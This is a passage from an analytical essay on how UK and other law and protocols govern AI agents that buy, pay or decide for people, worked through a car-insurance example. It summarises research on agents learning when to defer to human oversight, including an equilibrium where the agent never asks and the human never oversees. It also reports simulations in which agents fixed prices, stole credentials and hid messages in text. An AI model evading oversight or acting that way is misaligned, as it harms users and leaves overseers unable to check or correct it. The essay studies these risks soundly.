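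If a user wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs "open" mandates beforehand. These set conditions, such as which sellers and items are acceptable, but don't include a finished checkout. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, after the user leaves, the agent puts together a purchase that appears to fit the task. The merchant then issues a signed checkout and asks for a mandate, and the agent picks an open mandate whose conditions the checkout meets. The payment company Worldline gives the example of a shopper who wants a new model of trainers from one shop on release day, for less than €250. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* calls the signed instruction an "Intent Mandate", an older term, and says it gives the shop cryptographic certainty that the agent has authority to act.

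The shop benefits from knowing for certain that the agent has authority to buy, but this doesn't help the shopper judge whether the purchase is a good one. The trainers are an easy case because she has named the exact product. Insurance is harder because policies differ in many ways that matter, and a mandate can omit most of them.

Suppose the motorist also has a smaller second car. She signs a mandate that lets the agent buy one comprehensive policy for it, for no more than £450, within seven days. She normally chooses an excess of £250, but the mandate does not mention the excess. The agent might come across any of these quotes:

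| Premium | Excess | What the agent does | What she would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| £430 | £250 | Buys the policy | Bought it |
| £470 | £250 | Stops and asks her | Thought about it |
| £430 | £1,500 | Buys the policy | Refused it |

The mandate works well for the first quote and saves her from having to approve it. The £470 quote goes back to her because it is above the cap, and she can decide whether to pay the extra £20. The last quote passes every check, although she would have to pay £1,500 herself after a serious accident.

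She may well be better off with the £470 policy that the agent stopped at than with the £430 policy that it bought. If she has a 5% chance of making one large claim during the year, the expected cost of the £470 policy is £470 plus 5% of its £250 excess, or £482.50. The expected cost of the £430 policy is £430 plus 5% of its £1,500 excess, or £505. The £430 policy has the lower expected cost only if her chance of a large claim is below 3.2%, and even then she may not have £1,500 to spare. A price cap can also push an agent towards high-excess policies, since an insurer can bring its premium under the cap by raising the excess.

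She could add a condition that the excess must not exceed £300. The agent could check this without her only if the insurer's checkout gave the excess in machine-readable form. The mandate alone cannot ensure that, because AP2 leaves the details of product catalogues to separate commerce protocols. She might also care about windscreen cover, a courtesy car and who else may drive. With each condition she adds, fewer bad policies pass, but more acceptable ones come back to her for a decision. If she lists a dozen, the agent may escalate nearly every quote, leaving her with much of the work she wanted to delegate.

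Limits should cover the number of purchases as well as the price of each. If the only limit were a cap of £450 per purchase, an agent could make ten purchases of £430 each and spend £4,300. AP2's example flow places a requirement on the shopping agent that is meant to stop it from using the same authority twice, but this leaves open whether other parties can enforce such limits.

A simpler protection is to give the agent a wallet that holds only the money she puts in. If she loads £450 and gives the agent no way to add more or borrow, it cannot spend more than £450 in total, even if she has described the purchase badly. This does not cap every kind of harm, because a £430 policy with a false mileage on the form could leave her with a much larger bill after an accident.

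The mandate could also work against her in a dispute. If she complains about the £1,500 excess, the insurer can produce her signed mandate for a comprehensive policy at up to £450 and a receipt for a policy that meets those terms. These records prove that the agent stayed within its authority, but they don't address her complaint that she gave it too much authority.

### An agent that learns when to ask

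The policy with the high excess got through because no rule mentioned it. An alternative is to let the agent learn when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee". The action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees. In that case, the human's side can let it through, replace it or shut the agent down.

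The human cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule deliberately, to represent situations in which intervening by force would be too costly or impractical, and to study what would make an agent defer willingly. In the main version of the game, the agent and the human receive the same reward:

*R* = −*λ* × (unsafe action) − *c*<sub>ask</sub> × (agent asks) − *c*<sub>over</sub> × (human oversees)

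Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In one experiment, the penalty *λ* for an unsafe action is 50, and the penalties for asking and overseeing are 0.1 each. For a single step, if oversight always finds a safe alternative, asking and overseeing are worth their combined penalty of 0.2 whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If *λ* were 5, the threshold would be 4%. People therefore still set a limit in advance, but they do it by choosing a penalty for harm instead of listing forbidden actions.

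Overman and Bayati also prove a result for cases where the agent and the human have different rewards. They assume that the game has a "potential", a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward when that player alone changes strategy. Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation. The effect on the human is then

change for the human = change for the agent + change in a leftover term,

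where the leftover term is the part of the human's reward that the potential does not capture. If that term does not fall when the agent asks less often, any switch to playing that benefits the agent cannot harm the human.

The conclusion depends mostly on the two assumptions, which may not hold. The motorist may benefit from a question, for example because it reminds her that she now drives further to work, and then the leftover term could fall when the agent stops asking. The agent's provider may also earn commission on policies that she would have rejected. Overman and Bayati consider such conflicts and show that if the private part of each player's reward is never larger than *κ* per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's total reward by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on future rewards. At *γ* = 0.99, the value they use when training the agent in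 one experiment, the bound is 400*κ*, so even a small conflict at each step could add up to a considerable loss over time.

They also show that, if any safe combination of strategies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the effort alone without making it unsafe. But the players can also settle into a much worse stable outcome, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees, however dangerous the actions are. Oversight has no effect on an agent that acts without asking, so the human gains nothing by starting to oversee, and the agent gains nothing by asking a human who never oversees.

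The players avoided this outcome in both of Overman and Bayati's experiments. In the first, an agent had learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then placed lava across the route in three places. The simulated overseer could identify the dangerous moves but not the best ones, so it picked safe moves at random. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

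The second experiment is closer to the insurance task. Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but does not say what to buy or how much to spend. They trained one language model as the agent and another as the human on 114 of the scenarios, then tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human role chose to oversee in 99.8% of the risky situations and 2.7% of the safe ones.

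At these rates, an agent doing an insurance task with 100 safe steps would ask about four unnecessary questions, which most people could tolerate. It would fail to ask in about one of every 170 risky situations. In the worst run, however, it asked in 19.3% of safe situations, which would mean about 19 unnecessary questions for the same task.

These results are good, but the problem was easier than the motorist's. A language model that did not get bored or distracted played the human, and Overman and Bayati say that tests with real overseers remain important future work. They had also marked the risky situations beforehand, with a probability and a severity of harm for each, and built the scenarios so that a question followed by a check always led to a safe step. The agent learned to recognise situations like the marked ones. If nobody has marked anything like a £1,500 excess as risky, the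 agent may not recognise it as a reason to ask.

### How financial firms use agents now

UK financial firms already seem to rely on limits more than on approval when they let agents act. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in the sector on 26 October 2026, as Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It had 196 respondents, of which 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

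| How firms use agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions | 80% |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| With human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| With broad autonomy and limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

About 48 firms had agents that act within predefined rules, compared with about 23 whose agents need approval for certain actions and two with broadly autonomous agents. These groups overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. Pre-set limits are workable for many firms, but the figures don't show that such limits are safer. The figures also count firms, not agents, and a rule-bound agent could be doing something as minor as filing documents.

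Firms are also much more cautious about using agents for serious actions. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. For automated messages to customers, 16% already used agents, and 34% either did so or planned to. Many of the rules that firms now trust have therefore not yet been used to restrict agents that can spend the firms' money.

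The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon noted, and firms reported on themselves. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the results describe only the firms that took part, and they are hard to compare with earlier years because the respondents and questions changed. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), so a percentage of firms may be a poor guide to how most agents operate.

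JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest financial firms in the world, do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The summary also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices, because each kept responding to the others' trades.

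A limit on each program's trades might not prevent this, since every program could stay within its own limit while the group distorted the market. Mills reached a related conclusion about shared AI systems, that regulators can no longer supervise firms only one at a time (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*). In her June speech, Breeden suggested that regulators look at circuit breakers or kill switches that could restrict or halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These limits would also be set in advance, but a regulator would have to set them, because no single firm can see what all the other firms' agents are doing.

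## The case for holding organisations responsible at every level of autonomy

A third position is that regulators should let a firm choose how to control its agents, rather than require approval steps or pre-set limits, and hold the firm responsible for what the agents do. In the car insurance example, the comparison site could give its agent as much freedom as it liked, without showing the motorist an approval screen or capping what the agent can spend. But if the agent bought the wrong policy, the site would be as responsible as if an employee had bought it.

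Supporters think the firm can choose the controls better than a regulator can, because it knows how often its agent goes wrong and what each safeguard costs. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels one policy in 500 when it acts alone and one in 2,000 when customers check the cancellation first, and that a wrong cancellation costs the customer £2,000 on average. Checking then prevents £3 of harm per renewal. If the check costs the site £1 per renewal, because some customers give up halfway, a site that has to pay for the harm will add an approval step even if no rule requires it. A site whose agent made this mistake only once in 5,000 renewals would leave the step out, and its customers would lose very little.

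Uniform rules can't make this distinction. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the same problem in private contracts, where many large companies now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all. These bans cover even an agent that handles a supplier's own scheduling and invoices and never touches the buyer's data.

The argument depends on the firm paying for the harm. If the first site pays for only a quarter of the harm, approval saves it 75p per renewal and costs it £1. It will drop the approval step, although its customers are worse off without it.

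### What the UK's digital regulators have published

UK regulators come close to this position. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the FCA; the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the communications regulator Ofcom. In 2026 they published a foresight paper, a joint statement and a letter to ministers about agents. Readers can easily overestimate the legal weight of these documents.

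The DRCF's regulators consider that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is, JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI* reports. In their foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March, they describe agents that, in simulations, fixed prices, stole other users' credentials and hid messages in ordinary text. According to Mondaq's commentary, the paper's themes include clear thresholds at which an agent should defer to a person, especially where the outcome could change someone's legal position. The regulators caution that the paper "should not be taken as an indication of current or future policy".

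By the autumn, companies were preparing to launch personal AI agents in the UK. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the regulators' joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to these products. Its main principle, quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators ask businesses to consider how consumers will give an agent permission to act, how firms will disclose any commercial interest behind a recommendation, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right. They therefore leave businesses to work out which organisation is responsible when a provider, a comparison site and an insurer all had a part in the purchase.

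The DRCF (2026) sent its letter to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI on 16 November. The regulators want firms to approach them early, identify and meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

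Firms' duties come from statutes on consumer protection, data protection, online safety and financial services, and these documents explain how regulators interpret them. Misleading customers about what an agent can do breaks consumer law, and did so before the documents existed. A firm would not break the law merely by ignoring the request for an early conversation.

Consumers seem to want control over what an agent does, as well as someone to blame afterwards. Lewis Silkin also summarises a later DRCF report on consumers and AI, in which respondents called approval before action, confirmation before purchase, spending limits and clear "off" switches essential. In one survey cited there, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. If they did, firms would have a commercial reason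 to prevent errors even where the law did not make them pay. This would only work for errors that customers notice, and the motorist may not discover the wrong mileage until she makes a claim.

### Consumer law and senior managers

On 9 March 2026, the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, its guidance for businesses. The CMA's summary says that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The business is responsible even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026). RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that the guidance is not legally binding but treats a business's AI agents the same way as its human ones.

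In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The airline's chatbot dealt with customers on the airline's behalf, and the CMA wrote its guidance mainly for businesses that use agents in this way, for example to answer queries or process refunds. The motorist's agent deals with businesses on her behalf, so if the person who uses an agent is responsible for it, she could well be responsible for hers. Jonathan Armstrong, a partner at the law firm Punter Southall, says in TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* that "in most cases you'll be responsible for the AI you use". But in a survey by the public relations agency Eskenzi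 PR, which TechRadar reports, 40% thought that if an agent broke the law, the company that built it should be responsible, and 18% chose the person using it.

The company that sells a personal agent still has duties to its user. In its November statement on such products, the CMA (2026) says that businesses must give consumers clear information that does not mislead them or omit anything key, and that their terms must be fair. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 also requires the product to meet minimum standards of quality and fitness for purpose. But an agent may still occasionally buy a bad policy even if its provider meets all these duties, and consumer law does not make the provider compensate users for every poor choice.

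On 24 November the FCA published a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), setting out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) report that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

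The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime helps enforce this responsibility. A firm has to record which parts of the business each senior manager runs. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can take action against the manager if it can show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An insurer's head of motor insurance could defend herself by saying that she had tested a supplier's agent, restricted its powers and had people review its riskier actions, but not by saying that the agent had made the decision. The regime therefore gives managers a reason to adopt approval steps and pre-set limits, although it doesn't specify where these should apply.

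The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. An insurer should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help. Firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Checking an agent's authority may be difficult for now. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Mills Review recognises that the UK has not yet defined an identity for agents.

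### The launch of Muse in the UK

Meta's launch of Muse on 24 November was an early test of this approach. The regulators concentrated on what Meta told its users, what it did with their data, and which financial services it offered. None of them ordered Meta to add an approval step, and Muse already had one for purchases.

The CMA spent several weeks in discussion with Meta before the launch. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* quotes the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying that Meta had changed its terms and conditions as a result "to make them fairer". The CMA would next examine how Muse worked in practice. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that the CMA did not publish details of the changed clauses, so it is hard for anyone else to judge how much users gained. A clause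 about who pays for a mistaken purchase would matter far more to the motorist than one about closing her account.

Meta also agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting with the ICO, so that the regulator can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that the ICO had been clear with Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public is affected because an agent that reads the motorist's inbox also reads messages from people who have never used Muse. Since the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably leave it, though its duties under data protection law would remain.

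On the day Meta launched Muse in the UK, the FCA warned that a business may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. Authorisation is the FCA's permission to provide regulated services, and the warning named no companies. Meta had already held back some features. Seers reported for Reuters in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the UK version, unlike the American one, can't use bank balances, investment holdings and mortgage information to give personalised financial guidance. Meta told Reuters that it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

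This is reasonable evidence that a company will restrict its own agent when it expects to answer to a regulator, but weaker evidence for a rule that would have to work for everyone. Meta is a large company with lawyers and a reputation in the UK, and Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times since its American launch, while a small developer abroad might never speak to the CMA.

The regulators also asked users to take some precautions themselves. The ICO and CMA advised people to check which tasks an agent may carry out without approval and to think carefully about the information they share with it. The FCA told consumers to make sure they understood what protections, if any, they would have if something went wrong.

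### Who pays after the user clicks "approve"

Those protections depend largely on whether the user authorised the payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank or card company. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. If she did consent, the bank has usually met its obligations, even if the purchase was a bad one.

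For the insurance renewal, the rules would probably work as follows:

| What goes wrong | What the motorist approved | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals her card number from the agent and spends £900 | Nothing | Her card company, unless she was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays the insurer £615 | A payment of £590 | Open to dispute, because she did let the agent use the card |
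| The agent finds a fake insurer, which takes £590 | The payment to the fake insurer | Often her bank or card company, under separate rules |
| The agent buys a genuine policy for £590 but declares the wrong mileage | The purchase, and perhaps the mileage | The motorist |

The card company's exception for gross negligence could become important. TechRadar reports that many banks have had to remind customers not to give AI agents their banking credentials. A customer who ignored the reminder would have a weaker case for a refund than one who used a service that gave the agent a single-use card number.

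If the insurer was fake, the motorist's protection depends largely on how she paid. UK banks must generally reimburse consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The rules assume that the fraudster deceived the consumer, so approving the payment could help the motorist, because she saw the fake insurer's name and believed it. If the agent had paid without her approval, the fraudster would not have deceived her, and it is less clear that the rules would cover her. Card payments fall outside this scheme, but if she used a credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 can make the card company liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract on purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. Section 75 does not help her if a genuine insurer supplied exactly the policy that the agent ordered.

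American law treats delegation more strictly. The rules under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act cover payments from bank accounts, and limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card quickly. But if she gives another person her card or login and lets them make payments, she is liable for all their payments, including any she did not allow, until she tells the bank to stop accepting payments from them. The rules define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent does not count. A bank could argue that the agent is the motorist's tool and that she therefore made the payment herself, or that she gave her card to the provider. Either argument would leave her with the loss if the agent ignored her £700 limit.

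Under American law, whether a cardholder must pay a credit card charge can depend on whether the card's user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The distinction Thoughtworks drew for businesses can therefore affect cardholders too. The motorist gave the agent actual authority to spend £700. If it spends £900, the card company may argue that it had apparent authority, because anyone who saw it use her account and stored card would reasonably think it had permission.

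It can also be unclear whether a contract signed by an AI agent is binding. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes that contracts signed by such agents can be binding. But the Act does not specify when a badly mistaken action is attributable to that person, and Baker McKenzie notes that few American court decisions explicitly mention AI agents.

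The rules of agency have traditionally applied only to agents who are people or organisations. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the motorist sent the application herself and can't rely on a limit that the insurer never saw. A signed payment mandate would strengthen her position, since an insurer that had received a £700 limit could hardly claim it thought the agent could spend £900.

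An approval step can make the approver's position worse. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her two main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a light led the operators to think that an open valve had closed, and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Elish argues that many accounts of both accidents concentrated on human error.

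We can't tell from two disasters how often this happens, and both involved trained professionals. Yet the motorist knows much less about her agent than a pilot knows about an aircraft, and her click leaves a neater record. If the provider has a log showing that she accepted the application at 9.14 on Tuesday evening, it can use that to answer her complaint. Anyone who wants to hold organisations responsible should therefore be wary of approval steps that exist mainly to create such a record.

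Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, she must take reasonable care not to give the insurer wrong information. If she was careless and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce her claim in proportion. Suppose she paid a premium of £590 but would have paid £660 with the correct mileage. On a £6,000 claim for damage to her car, the insurer would owe 590/660, or £5,364, and she would lose £636.

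Whether she was careless might depend on the approval screen. If it showed "8,000 miles" in large type and she accepted it, the insurer has a good argument. If it showed only "Renew car insurance, £590", she can say she had no reasonable chance to notice. She could also try to recover the £636 from the provider under the Consumer Rights Act, which requires traders to use reasonable care and skill when providing services. She would have to prove the agent made the mistake, perhaps with records the provider holds, and many people would not go to court for £636. A provider that expects few such claims pays for only a fraction of the harm, like the comparison site that drops its approval step.

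### Does the provider need authorisation?

The motorist would be in a stronger position if the FCA had authorised the provider. Authorised firms must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. Customers of these firms can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

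The Paypers lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require FCA authorisation. UK law also regulates insurance, which isn't on that list. A company that arranges insurance contracts for other people, buys insurance as their agent or advises them on a policy normally needs authorisation if it does so as a business and for payment, including commission from insurers. It doesn't need authorisation just for giving a customer and an insurer a way to communicate.

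An agent that compares quotes, recommends one, and completes and submits the application does much more than provide a means of communication. A provider could argue that the motorist is buying the policy herself with software, just as she would with a browser that fills in her address. That argument is stronger when she directs each step than when the agent chooses the policy alone, so greater autonomy may make the provider more likely to need authorisation. The FCA's test is what the agent actually does, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), so a provider may need to reconsider whether it needs authorisation when it adds features.

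If the motorist reaches the agent through a price-comparison site, the site will normally be authorised already and is responsible for the service, even though another company built the agent. If she uses the provider's agent directly, there may be no authorised firm between her and the insurer. Muse lists renewing car insurance among its UK tasks, and it is unclear from the FCA's general statement whether Meta needs authorisation for it.

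An unauthorised provider could also cause trouble for the insurer. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, if a customer makes a contract with an authorised insurer because of something an unauthorised intermediary did in the course of a regulated activity, the insurer may be unable to enforce it against her. She may be able to recover her premium, though a court can uphold the contract if it considers this fair. Insurers therefore also have a reason to ask who provides an agent before they accept its application.

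### Whether existing law is enough

Critics accept that organisations should be responsible but doubt that existing law can hold them responsible. On 22 September 2026 six banks, including NatWest, ING and Bank of America, published principles for shopping with AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks complain of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of dispute processes that leave out some of the companies involved. They also worry that some providers could favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. Banks have an interest in this argument because they often refund customers first and would like technology companies to share the cost, but the insurance example suggests that their complaint about liability is fair.

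In an April blog post, the DRCF acknowledged that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). It also reported that firms wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, which would be more specific than a single principle for every level. Mondaq's commentary finds a contradiction in the foresight paper, where the regulators treat existing frameworks as adequate but describe harms that look quite unlike those the frameworks were meant for.

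The speed of change adds to this difficulty, because a duty to prevent foreseeable harm is hard to apply to abilities an agent did not have when the firm last tested it. In *Agents of change*, her June speech on financial stability to the European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task the latest AI models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. Advances in the spring of 2026 suggested an even faster pace. She said that the Bank had been surprised and should prepare for more surprises.

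Forecasts about insurance have also quickly become outdated. *AI agents to be 'powerful gatekeepers'* reports that the FCA expected agents might be able to switch people's insurance with delegated authority by 2030. Within months of the Mills Review, Meta was advertising insurance renewal in the UK, although Muse still needed approval before buying anything.

The regulators reply that their laws apply to what a business does, whatever technology it uses, and that guidance can settle new questions as they arise. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post for the ICO, concedes that agents raise "some novel questions". For example, permission to use data may change while an agent works, and people may not understand the particular risks of the actions they authorise. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy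 Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, and will keep assessing agents as they change. Organisations that responded to the DRCF also wanted clearer explanations of current rules, not a new act of Parliament specifically about agents, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*.

The reply is persuasive that agents fall under the law, since nobody has found a good reason why a misleading advertisement should become lawful because an agent wrote it. It is less helpful to a consumer who has to find out which of four companies caused her loss. Guidance can recommend that those companies keep records and agree who will deal with complaints, but it can't change who bears the loss after an authorised payment. Changing that would probably take new rules or legislation, as it did when the UK made banks reimburse victims of transfer scams.

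Responsibility after the event also assumes that money can repair the harm. A comparison site can pay £2,000 for a wrong cancellation, but it may not have the funds to compensate 50,000 customers after one faulty update, and money cannot fully compensate a person for some decisions. Loosemore, who helped to set up the UK's Government Digital Service, raises this concern about public services, which are often "profoundly consequential" for the people who use them. He argues that the rules for agents in public services should not simply follow those for shopping. He says he knows of no senior person in government who has published a position on how it will deal with agents that use these services on citizens' behalf.

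## The case for reserving some decisions to people by law

Supporters of a fourth position want the law to require that people make certain decisions, whatever a contract or company policy allows. Examples include dismissing an employee, refusing someone a loan and choosing a patient's treatment. Such decisions can change someone's life, and money paid years later may not undo the harm. The people affected also have little say in how the organisation decides. A job applicant who dislikes an employer's software can hardly negotiate a different process, so her agreement to it doesn't mean much.

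Supporters also think that someone affected by a serious decision should be able to put her case to a person who can understand it and change the result. If an insurer refuses the motorist because she made two claims in one year, she might explain that a neighbour's tree caused both. An underwriter may accept this explanation, but software that only counts claims can't consider it.

Opponents of such laws argue that human decision-makers are often tired, hurried or prejudiced, and that a machine may treat people more consistently. If the aim is accuracy, the case for requiring a human weakens as machines improve, but a right to be heard by a person doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Existing laws serve both aims to some extent, and it isn't always clear which one lawmakers intended.

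### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Europe's main law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has given explicit consent, or when EU or national law permits them (TLT, *SCHUFA case*). An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 is therefore weaker than a strict rule reserving such decisions to people, because it lets a machine decide when a contract makes that necessary.

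It also fits an insurer's decision about the motorist better than her own agent's decisions for her. She had no part in choosing the process if the insurer's software rejects her application, but she asked for the automation if her agent picks a policy, and the agent's provider would probably rely on her contract or consent.

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision, so what that person does matters. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it explained only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. When Hesse's data protection authority rejected her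 complaint, she went to court. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was responsible for accepting or rejecting her application.

The CJEU disagreed. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score automatically and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the court noted a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, any human involvement at the banks made no difference because the banks almost always followed the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

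The court reasoned in part that if only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have received no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have had to tell her, because it would have made no automated decision. The lender might have owed her an explanation but generally wouldn't have had the information needed to give one, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making under the GDPR* points out.

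The ruling matters for AI agents because companies often describe an agent's output as a proposal. Suppose an insurer's agent proposes to refuse 100 applications and an employee confirms 99 of the refusals. The insurer can call these the employee's decisions. But on the court's reasoning, the agent's proposals may themselves be the automated decisions, because who decided depends on how strongly the outcome followed from the proposal.

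The court did not specify what counts as "strongly", and the 99% figure alone is not enough to decide. The employee may have confirmed 99 refusals because she read every file and the agent was right, or she may have confirmed them without opening a file. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. When an agent and its reviewer work for the same insurer, the customer can at least ask the insurer to explain. But Europe's data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a token gesture by an employee does not count as human involvement.

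### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An insurer can now normally let software refuse the motorist, but it must tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and give her access to a human who can intervene.

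A stricter rule still applies to special category data, which includes information about health. If the software uses the motorist's epilepsy to refuse her, the insurer needs her explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, it must show a substantial public interest and also that the decision is either necessary for a contract with her or required or authorised by law. These conditions don't apply to a refusal based on her postcode and past claims. For most decisions, then, UK law gives people a way to reach a human afterwards but does not require a human to make the decision.

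The safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and the Act does not fully define meaningful involvement. It tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. It also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. In principle, a minister could propose that a single click counts as meaningful involvement in some kinds of decision.

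The Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval button would probably be enough, because it provides that opportunity even if the person pressing it never reads the proposal.

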